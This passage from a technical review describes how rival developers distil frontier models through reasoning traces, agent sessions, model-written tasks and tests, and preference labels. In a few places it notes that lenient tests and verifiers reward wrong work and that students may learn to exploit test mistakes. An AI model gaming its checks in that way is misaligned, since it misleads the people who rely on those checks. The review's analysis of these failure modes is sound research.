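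许's report gives neither the student's score before training nor the number of traces, so the result is hard to interpret. The table shows what the result would mean for three invented starting scores.

| Score before training | Change with summaries | Change with full traces | Share of the full-trace gain lost with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +31.8 | +40.4 | 21% |
| 70% | +1.8 | +10.4 | 83% |
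| 75% | −3.2 | +5.4 | More than all of it |

In the first case, hiding the traces would be a modest obstacle, because a follower could get most of the improvement from summaries. In the second, hiding them would remove most of the benefit of distillation. In the third, a follower would do better not to train on the summaries. The two published scores are consistent with all three cases.

The number of traces also matters, because a larger collection costs more and is easier to notice. A provider would worry far more about a gain from ten thousand traces than about the same gain from ten million. It would also help to know how Anthropic matched the two training sets. Full traces are longer than summaries, so if both sets covered the same number of problems, the student trained on full traces saw much more text. The extra text could explain some of its advantage, and a follower limited to summaries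 might recover part of that advantage by collecting more of them.

Chance variation on the test itself is a smaller concern. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so if each student model attempted every problem once, they solved 402 and 359. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of 8.6 points is unlikely to be luck. However, two training runs on the same data can also produce models with different scores, and one run of each kind wouldn't be enough to measure that variation.

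OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's tests are too narrow or too wide, and that its tasks have leaked into models' training data. Both students took the same test, which limits the effect on the comparison. Still, if Claude had seen some of the original fixes in training, a full trace might pass on more of what it had memorized than a summary would, which would make the traces look more useful for new software than they are.

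The experiment doesn't measure leverage either, because both students learned from Claude. A follower who can see only Claude's summaries can still get full traces from an open-weight model. If those traces brought the same student to 75%, Claude's full traces would have a leverage of 5.4 points and its summaries −3.2. That would make a stronger case for hiding traces than the 8.6-point difference alone, because a follower would have no reason to buy the summaries. If the open-weight traces brought the student to only 60%, Claude's summaries would still be well worth buying.

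OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about exact traces. Its November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, argues for protecting them on cybersecurity grounds. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes the experiment behind this conclusion, in which OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. O’Shei gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Both companies have an interest in this finding, because they use the value of the traces to justify withholding something that customers pay for and often want to see.

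Javaheri and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama student did worse immediately after fine-tuning on data based on summaries than on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two versions were nearly level, and both were ahead of a student that had skipped distillation. The pattern was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. This fits their account of distillation, in which rough working can be enough to lift the student's success rate from near zero, and reinforcement learning with a verifier then improves it further.

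The disagreement with OpenAI may stem from how much reinforcement learning each team used, or from the tasks. Javaheri and colleagues worked only with mathematics, where the verifier needs little computing power and is nearly always right, and with models far smaller than a commercial laboratory would train. For a follower in that position, full traces save computing time more than they add ability. Reinforcement learning is harder on software tasks, since each attempt can take many steps and the tests may miss errors, so the teacher's exact reasoning could well remain more valuable there. 许's report doesn't say whether Anthropic's student models went through reinforcement learning before they were tested. If they didn't, a follower who added it might see a gap of less than 8.6 points between full traces and summaries.

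## Recorded agent sessions and tool use

To fix a bug in real software, a model has to find the right file, run the program, change the code and test the result. It does this through a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and sends back their output. The full record of the session is called a trajectory. A follower can fine-tune a student on a frontier model's trajectories much as it would on worked solutions to math problems.

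### Inside a bug-fixing session

Suppose a booking program reserves two rooms instead of one when one meeting ends at ten and the next starts at ten. The record of a session to fix it opens with the harness's instructions, a list of tools and the user's bug report. The model writes a short thought that the program may mishandle equal times, then a command to search the code for the function that counts rooms. The harness returns a file name. The model opens the file, and the harness returns 80 lines of code. The model then writes and runs a small script with the two meetings, which prints 2, reproducing the bug. The model edits the function to process endings before beginnings, runs the script again and gets 1. It runs the program's existing tests, which pass, and submits a patch, a list of the lines to add and remove. Agents typically locate the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the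 code and check the fix in that order, according to *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025).

The model wrote only the thoughts and commands, and these are the training targets. The bug report, the 80 lines of code and the test output are context, which the student reads but doesn't learn to predict. The fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the token $x_t$ given everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 if the teacher wrote that token and 0 otherwise.

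In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested training on tool output as well as the agent's own turns. The model trained on both solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for one trained only on the agent's turns. They suspect that predicting long, noisy logs takes capacity away from learning what to do. A developer can also leave out some of the teacher's steps. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes the OpenSWE dataset, whose makers excluded from the loss any step that led to an error message, so the student sees the mistake but is trained to imitate only the recovery.

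### Getting reinforcement learning started

As with mathematics problems, reinforcement learning can't teach the student a task that it always fails. Agents are more likely to fail every attempt because a session needs many good steps in a row. Suppose a session takes 20 steps, the student gets each one right with probability 0.7, and it can't recover from an error. It will finish the task 0.08% of the time, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If demonstrations raise the probability per step to 0.9, the student will finish 12% of the time, and 65% of groups will contain a success. Real agents can recover from some errors, so the true numbers are less extreme.

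One student model in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a Llama with 8 billion parameters, solved none of the customer-service tasks in the τ-Bench benchmark, so its training could not start with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on another model's sessions raised its score on the retail tasks to 15.2%, and reinforcement learning then added about one percentage point. Base models need a similar start. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) first fine-tuned two of them on successful sessions from the open-weight Kimi-K2 so that they could work in a harness.

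A student model that already succeeds sometimes may not need fine-tuning on a teacher's actions before reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 started at 3.4% on the same retail tasks. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score to 23.9%, compared with 23.5% when fine-tuning on the teacher's actions came first. Singhal and colleagues also report that very long fine-tuning reduces what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

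### SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and their successors

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) released 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, with working software and tests for each task. They collected 491 successful sessions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Scores were still rising at 491 sessions, and budget was the main limit on collecting more.

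The SWE-smith team used models and simple programs to plant bugs in working code, creating about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. They made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 36% succeeded. Keeping at most three successful sessions per task left 5,016. After training on these, the same Qwen model scored 40.2%, compared with 58.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness. When trained on 500 sessions, it scored 28.2%, well above SWE-Gym's result from a similar number, so the tasks or the sessions must have been better as well as more numerous.

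Most of the large datasets since then have used open-weight teachers. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (*SERA*, 2026) chose open-weight teachers because proprietary models were too expensive for repeated experiments and often hid their reasoning. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a set of 71,000 sessions from DeepSeek-V3.2. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Open-SWE-Traces*, 2026) collected 207,489 sessions from MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Some projects still use proprietary teachers, such as *SWE-Next* (2026), which used 3,700 sessions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

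| Dataset | Teacher | Sessions | SWE-bench Verified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0 → 20.6 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8 → 40.2 |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | Selected from about 72,000 | 24.4 → 49.5 |
| Scale-SWE | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,000 | 22.0 → 64.0 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | 51.6 → 61.7 |

The students all have about 30 billion parameters, but they aren't all the same model, and the harnesses differ. When Ahmad and colleagues ran the Scale-SWE model themselves, it scored 59.2%. The student in the last row started from a model that its makers had already trained for coding, so a ten-point gain there may be as hard to achieve as a much larger gain from a weaker model.

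By late 2026 these scores were well below those of the best open-weight models. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) cites a score of 95.4% for GLM 5.3. The paper uses GLM 5.3 as the teacher for 5,704 tasks in reorganizing code, of which it solved 4,889. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the students in *Terminal-Universe* (2026) rose from 46.2% to 58.1% after training on 32,000 sessions. Singhal and colleagues made agent sessions a tenth of the text used in midtraining. NVIDIA's larger model then solved 15.7% of the long tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, up from 11.7%.

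Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, directly tested whether a proprietary teacher would have done better. They took 8,100 successful sessions from each of four teachers, all on the same tasks and in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest score of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its sessions scored only 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3% and its student scored 20.6%, so Claude's leverage in this comparison was −5.1 points.

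DeepSeek's sessions averaged 7.3 turns and Claude's 3.8, but the team's tests ruled out length as the explanation. The team instead attributes the gap to DeepSeek's habit of inspecting files, acting and then checking the result. DeepSeek inspected the relevant file or folder before acting about five times as often as Claude. When the team excluded these inspections from the training targets in DeepSeek's sessions, the student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when it excluded the same number of turns at random. This suggests that the inspections matter. But the comparison covers only tasks that all four teachers could solve, which excludes the harder ones where a follower would have most reason to pay for Claude.

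### Learning from actions when the reasoning is hidden

Providers can hide a frontier model's reasoning, but they have to send the customer its actions, because the customer's computer carries them out. Fine-tuning on the actions alone teaches a student model to act without working out why. Penaloza and colleagues instead put the actions into the student's prompt as a hint during training, and let the student write its own reasoning. They call the hint privileged information, meaning the model has it in training but not in use.

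For each training task they kept the shortest successful session and turned it into a hint. This could be the full list of tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a summary that the student wrote itself. The student then attempted the task with the hint in view and received a reward. Training made the successful attempts more likely both with the hint and without it. The method, π-Distill, maximizes

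$$J = \alpha\,J_{\text{hint}} + (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{no hint}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. With the hint, the objective is

$$J_{\text{hint}} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $s$ the session so far, $h$ the hint and $R$ the reward, averaged over attempts made with the hint. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the student's behaviour with the hint differs from its behaviour without it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The penalty discourages attempts that the student could not have produced without the hint. The other term, $J_{\text{no hint}}$, uses the same attempts to train the student's behaviour without the hint, with a similar penalty.

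They also tried on-policy self-distillation, in which the student attempts each task without the hint. Training penalizes each token by how far it departs from what the student would have written with the hint. This gives a follower token-by-token correction without access to the teacher's probabilities.

The experiments used DeepSeek V3.1 as the teacher. Its weights and reasoning are open, so the team could withhold the reasoning from some students and give it to others. The students trained on 500 retail tasks from τ-Bench, in which an agent helps shoppers, and 45 tasks from Travel Planner. The tests were 115 new retail tasks, 180 new travel plans and 50 airline tasks of a kind they hadn't trained on. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with π-Distill at $\alpha = 0.5$.

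| Training | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| RL only | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| SFT on actions, then RL | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT on actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| The teacher, DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |

Under the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, this student scored 5.6 points lower on retail tasks and one point lower on travel planning when it trained without the teacher's reasoning. π-Distill made up both losses, also without the reasoning. But its retail advantage over the standard recipe with full reasoning is small, and its Travel Planner result varied by about seven points between runs. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, π-Distill beat the standard recipe with full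 reasoning on retail tasks at only one of the three settings of $\alpha$.

Hidden reasoning was a much bigger obstacle for the Llama model that had started at zero. It failed even with hints, so it had to learn from ordinary demonstrations first. Fine-tuning on actions alone brought it to 0.7% on retail tasks, compared with 15.2% when the training data included the reasoning. A follower with a weak student model could get the reasoning from an open-weight teacher model and then use a frontier model's actions as hints.

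The study did not distill a proprietary model. The actions of a model such as Claude might be less useful as hints because it looks at files less often before acting.

### Errors, harnesses and the cost of long sessions

A student that imitates successful sessions learns what to do in situations the teacher reached. One bad edit can put it in a situation the data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. If the student has a 2% chance at each step of entering a situation outside the data, it does so in 33% of 20-step sessions and 87% of 100-step ones.

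The SWE-smith student shows what such a failure can look like. More than a quarter of its sessions contained at least ten repetitive actions in a row, often opening one part of a file after another, compared with under 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sessions. A run of ten was associated with an 89% chance of failure, and making the harness interrupt the repetition didn't seem to fix more bugs. Imitation may not have caused the repetition, though. Pan and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model got stuck in loops on 29.4% of tasks before any training on sessions and 23.8% afterwards.

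The evidence is mixed on whether showing the student more errors and failed sessions would fix this. When Ahmad and colleagues trained on all their sessions instead of only the successful ones, the score on a test covering several programming languages rose from 49.6% to 57.1%. The full set was also about three times as large, which could explain the gain. Yang, Tao and colleagues compared the longest and shortest successful sessions on the same tasks. The longest contained more errors and produced slightly worse students.

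Student models also adapt to the tools in their training data. In the Open-SWE-Traces experiments, changing the harness lowered scores by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The differences were larger at NVIDIA, where one model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness but only 42.1% in OpenAI's Codex. After midtraining that included sessions from more than ten harnesses, it scored 63.5% in OpenHands and 61.1% in Codex. Singhal and colleagues caution that they didn't test the same number of sessions from a single harness, so the variety of harnesses may not be the reason for the improvement.

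Each example is expensive as well. A successful SWE-Gym session averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, and the harness normally resends the whole history every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the teacher reads 190,000 tokens over 19 turns and 2.85 million over 75, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Shen and colleagues put the cost of a SWE-smith session at about $0.52. If all 17,906 attempts cost that much, each of the 5,016 sessions kept for training cost about $1.86. Sessions can also be too long for the student, and the SERA team, which trained on at most 32,000 tokens at a time, had to cut some short.

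### Sessions recorded in ordinary work

Ordinary use of a coding agent produces the same records that a rival developer would collect as training data. The harness needs the bug report, the commands and their results to work, so they all pass through the customer's computer. If the program's tests pass at the end, the customer also has a checked training example. A provider could hardly withhold the agent's actions without making the product useless.

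Deliberate collection may still stand out. The 491 successful SWE-Gym sessions amount to more than 9,000 exchanges, and SWE-smith tried many tasks more than once. Logs from real customers have no such pattern, because each customer was doing different work. Companies that sell coding tools, or that pass requests on to several providers, may handle complete sessions and can keep copies. If one of them sells its logs, a follower can train on a frontier model's work without opening an account. Perplexity, an AI search company, has already shared agent sessions openly, contributing some of those in NVIDIA's midtraining data as a partner in the project.

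Many ordinary sessions come without tests, but that may not make them much less useful as training data. Shen and colleagues trained student models on up to 7,400 sessions, using either sessions whose patch fully matched a reference patch or sessions they hadn't checked at all. Both groups of models did about equally well.

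## Frontier models as authors of tasks, tests and rubrics

Fine-tuning needs a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score whatever the student tries, and it uses tasks up quickly. A group of attempts that all succeed teaches the student as little as a group that all fail. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

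$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.95$ and 8% at $p = 0.99$. As the student masters a set of tasks, it stops learning from most of them, and the developer has to find harder ones.

Developers have language models write tasks because people don't write enough of them. TACO, one of the largest collections of human-written programming problems, has about 26,000, and Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACECODER* that developers have already used such contest problems heavily in pretraining. Bugs in real software are limited too, because new ones appear only at the pace of software development, as *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes.

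### What a usable task contains

A task for an agent needs an environment and a verifier as well as instructions. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying a red mug in a shopping app. The app needs code for searching products and placing orders. Its database needs a red mug, a customer account and enough other products to make the agent search. The verifier here is a short program that checks the database afterwards to see whether the agent placed the right order.

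Szot and colleagues, who work at Apple, also have the model write a solver, a program that completes the task using the same tools as the agent. If $D_0$ is the starting database, $D_1$ the database after the solver has run, and $v$ the verifier's output (1 for success and 0 for failure), they keep the task only when

$$v(D_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(D_1) = 1$$

The first condition removes tasks that count as finished before the agent has done anything. The second removes tasks the solver can't complete and verifiers that reject its work. A verifier that accepts too much can still pass both conditions. If it checks only for an order of any mug, it will reward an agent for buying a blue one when the task specified another color.

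The developer then has to check how difficult the tasks are for the student. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight Qwen3-32B attempt 11,636 contest problems ten times each, and kept the roughly 3,300 that it solved between 20% and 90% of the time. A different student, or the same student after more training, would need a different selection.

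Some tasks, such as writing a research report, have no result that a program can check, but the model can write a rubric for them. If the task is to find which cities have reopened tram lines since 1990, the rubric might require a list of cities, a date for each and a source for each date. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained on synthetic tasks built around tree-structured rubrics of this kind.

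### Unit tests for coding problems

Zeng and colleagues began with 124,006 questions from public collections. GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model, rewrote each as a clear exercise and wrote about 20 tests for it without running any code. Many of the tests were wrong, so the team had the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a program for each exercise and deleted every test that the program failed. The team also dropped exercises with fewer than five tests left. The final set had 87,149 exercises and 1.38 million tests, about 39% fewer tests than GPT-4o-mini had written.

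The team then used the harder exercises for reinforcement learning. After six hours of training on eight chips, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's average score on coding benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 52.3. The version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions improved only from 55.2 to 55.9. A base model also has a lot to learn about answering in the expected form, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the exercises improved programming skill.

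*KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write solutions and tests for coding questions, many of which GPT-4o also wrote, with open-weight models writing others. GPT-4o wrote each solution and its tests together, and the team kept them if the solution passed and the tests exercised every branch of its code. Otherwise GPT-4o started again from scratch, with up to ten attempts per question. All ten attempts failed for only 4% of the simplest questions, compared with 51% of those modelled on problems from the contest site Codeforces. The process yielded 279,000 questions with solutions and tests, and rewriting them in another format brought the total to 447,000. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 of these raised the average scores of two 7-billion-parameter models from 52.3 to 54.0 and from 47.6 to 50.3.

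Both projects keep a test only if a model's program passes it. This removes faulty tests, but it also removes tricky tests that expose real bugs in the program. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the same weakness in rStar-Coder, a Microsoft dataset whose checking procedure tends to discard the most challenging tests.

To find tricky tests, Zhang, Yan and colleagues had a language model write programs that were almost right, then write tests to break them. A known correct solution supplied the expected output for each test. After reinforcement learning with the problems' original tests, Qwen3-32B scored 65.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. It scored 67.8 with the new tests and 65.8 with tests that a model wrote without seeing faulty programs. The method needs a trustworthy solution to each problem, which is easy to get for a published contest problem but not for one that a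 model has just invented.

### Bugs planted in working software

The SWE-smith project used the software's existing tests instead of having a model write new ones. After planting a bug, it ran those tests and kept the bug as a task if at least one test that used to pass now failed. Every such task can be solved by undoing the change that introduced the bug.

Proprietary models did much of the remaining work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out how to install each program, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote most of the bugs that models generated. A language model then wrote a bug report for the student model to read. Yang and colleagues report that the 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 in total and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

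They also compared four ways of making bugs. For each, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on 507 successful sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested the student on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model introduces a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
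| A model undoes a past change to the software | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A simple program alters the code | 40.2% | 0 | 8.6% |

Asking a model outright for a bug was the most reliable way to get one, but those bugs were the least useful for training. A simple program that makes edits such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator did about as well as the best model-based methods, which scored at most 0.6 points higher, well within the margin of error. Models were somewhat more useful for writing bug reports. Student models trained with model-written reports scored 7.7%, about the same as those trained with the original human reports (7.8%) and slightly above those trained with a fixed template (6.4%). All these student models were trained to imitate Claude's sessions, so the comparison may not hold for reinforcement learning.

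Later work has improved the yield and reduced the need for a general model. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) maps which functions the existing tests cover and plants bugs only in those functions, which produced about 140,000 candidate bugs from 77 projects. SWE-at-Scale reverses real bug fixes and uses them to train a dedicated model that turns correct code into buggy code. A follower with such a model can make new bugs without querying another developer's model.

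### Invented apps and databases

A model can invent the whole setting for tasks that bugs and coding exercises don't cover, such as booking travel or handling a customer's order. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with its own open-weight model rather than a rival's. An agent collected data on a topic, such as hotels, restaurants and attractions in Chinese cities, and stored it in a database. It wrote functions to look up the data, then a simple task with a solution and a verifier. It made the task harder in steps, updating the solution and verifier each time.

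One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and other limits apply to cheaper hotels. Finding a valid plan requires searching a great many combinations, but checking a plan takes only a few comparisons.

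This difference lets a model write tasks that it usually can't solve. On a sample of 50 tasks, the DeepSeek model that wrote them succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 62% for GPT-5. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. But one success doesn't prove that a task is sound, because a lenient verifier might have accepted a bad plan.

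Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved DeepSeek's model on three tool-use benchmarks with unfamiliar tools, while training on search and coding tasks did not. DeepSeek has since added more checks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent builds a coding task and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and a separate agent reads their sessions to look for factual errors, scoring that doesn't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.

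Apple's SynthAPI project used a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write 64 apps with 10,472 functions in total, then 458,752 tasks with databases and verifiers. Szot and colleagues found reinforcement learning too expensive for the 849 models they wanted to compare, so they fine-tuned the models on successful sessions from the open-weight GLM-5.2. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rose from 26.4% to 77.0% on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps. The gain reflects both Gemini's tasks and GLM's demonstrations. The project didn't try having an open-weight model write the tasks, so its results don't show how much of the gain depended on using Gemini.

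A model can also simulate the software itself. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language model generates the result of each tool call, which avoids writing and debugging an app. *SynthTools* created 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks this way. But simulated results can contradict each other as a task gets more complicated, and the simulator has to answer every tool call throughout training. If the simulator were a frontier model, the follower would have to keep sending requests to the model's owner. Apps written by Gemini, by contrast, run on the developer's own computers.

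### How errors in tests affect rewards

Tests that accept some wrong programs distort rewards as well as fine-tuning data. If 20% of attempts are correct and all of them pass, but 10% of the wrong ones pass too, only 71% of accepted attempts are correct. On a harder task where 2% of attempts are correct, the share falls to 17%, so weak tests do the most damage on the tasks that are hardest for the student. A wrong program that passes adds one bad example to a fine-tuning set, but in reinforcement learning the student can be rewarded every time it writes that program again.

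Tests can also reject correct work. Many projects give a reward only if the program passes every test, so a single wrong test can deny a correct program its reward. If 2% of tests are wrong and each question has 16 tests, about 28% of questions have at least one wrong test. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests reduces this problem. When Zhang, Yan and colleagues did so, their model's score rose from 67.8 to 68.4.

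Published error rates measure several different things. KodCode tested its procedure on existing questions that came with trusted tests. After a manual review of ambiguous cases, 78 of the 80 solutions it accepted for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, were correct, as were 189 of 190 for LiveCodeBench. The error rates for the solutions are low, but they don't measure the quality of the generated tests, because a correct solution can pass a very weak set of tests.

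A better measure is how often tests accept a wrong solution. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two collections of software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong fix. SWE-bench Verified uses tests from real software projects, so human-written tests have this problem too.

It can be hard to tell whether the test or the program is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that broke a problem's rules about valid inputs, and others so demanding that most correct programs ran out of time. In another case, new tests lowered the pass rate by 7.3 percentage points among solutions labelled correct, and the failing solutions turned out to have real bugs.

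Zhang's own experiment measured how weak tests affect a student model. It trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or automatically generated ones (about 105 per task). For the main model, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the version trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the version trained with the generated tests. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones confirmed real bugs in 48%, so the generated tests may have been at fault in many of the other cases. The wrong programs resembled mistakes the model already made before training, and they didn't become more common as training went on.

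This is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Qwen3-32B gained 2.4 points from better tests on much harder problems, and a stronger student may be better at finding what its tests miss. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which consistent errors of this kind made training collapse, although students tolerated random errors well.

No one seems to have published comparable error rates for model-written rubrics. Like a test, a rubric can leave out something important or demand something false, but running a known solution won't reveal the mistake. A person or another model has to read the rubric to find it.

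### One task, many attempts

A task can produce new training data every time the student attempts it, whereas a worked solution gives the student one example to imitate. KodCode used 9,500 questions for reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts each time a question came up. If its batch size of 256 refers to questions, each one came up about seven times over 256 steps and received about 110 attempts. A follower that reuses a task across several training runs and model versions could collect thousands of attempts, while the frontier model writes the task only once.

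Developers can get more use out of a task by changing the data behind it. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. The first paired each of 32,768 different instructions with one database. The second paired each of 8,192 instructions with four databases, covered twice as many apps and included more irrelevant data. The 9-billion-parameter student scored 53.0% on AppWorld with the first set and 56.2% with the second.

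The student also isn't limited to the author's abilities. DeepSeek's model could improve on tasks that it had written and usually failed, because the verifier recognized its rare successes. But if the author needn't solve the task reliably, a follower's own model may be good enough, which weakens the case for paying for a frontier model. A frontier model is more likely to be worth the money for difficult problems where correct tests are hard to write, such as the contest-style questions on which GPT-4o often failed. None of these projects trained the same student on tasks from a proprietary author and from an open-weight one, so the advantage of a proprietary author is still unknown.

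A follower does gain training data that contains no frontier answers. The student is not trained on the frontier model's solutions or phrasing, and hiding the frontier model's reasoning makes little difference because the follower doesn't need it. A provider that examined the finished student for its own model's style would find little. There could be exceptions. For example, if the frontier model's tests contained an unusual mistake, the student might learn to reproduce it because doing so would earn the reward.

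## Preference labels and reward models trained on them

Automatic tests can't rank two short stories or determine which of two correct programs is easier to read. Training a model on tasks like these requires judgments, which a rival developer can buy in advance by having a frontier model compare a set of answers once. The developer then stores the verdicts and trains on them as often as it likes.

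### From verdicts to rewards

The follower collects several answers to each prompt from its own student, other models or both. It then has the judge score each answer or pick the better of two. Scores convert easily into pairs. If four answers to one prompt get 4.5, 4, 3 and 2 out of 5, they make six pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

One use for the pairs is to train a reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number $r$ for an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

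$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer with a reward of 2 should beat one with a reward of 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the judge's choice. The trained reward model can then supply the reward in reinforcement learning, even for answers the frontier model did not compare.

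Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the student's starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible student under that objective, $\pi^*$, satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

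for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The student's own probabilities can then take the place of the reward. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, so that $d(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the current student $\pi$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

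$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)$$

At the start, the student is identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $d$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference in brackets becomes 0.46. This implies a 61% chance that the preferred answer wins, and the loss falls to 0.49. Over an answer of 300 tokens, a tenfold change in likelihood averages less than 1% per token. Pairs that the student still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

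DPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning because the student model generates no text during training. It also works on a fixed dataset of comparisons that someone else collected.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of preference labels from GPT-4. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving its reasons. The scores yielded 340,025 comparison pairs. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family so that writing style alone wouldn't reveal which answer scored higher.

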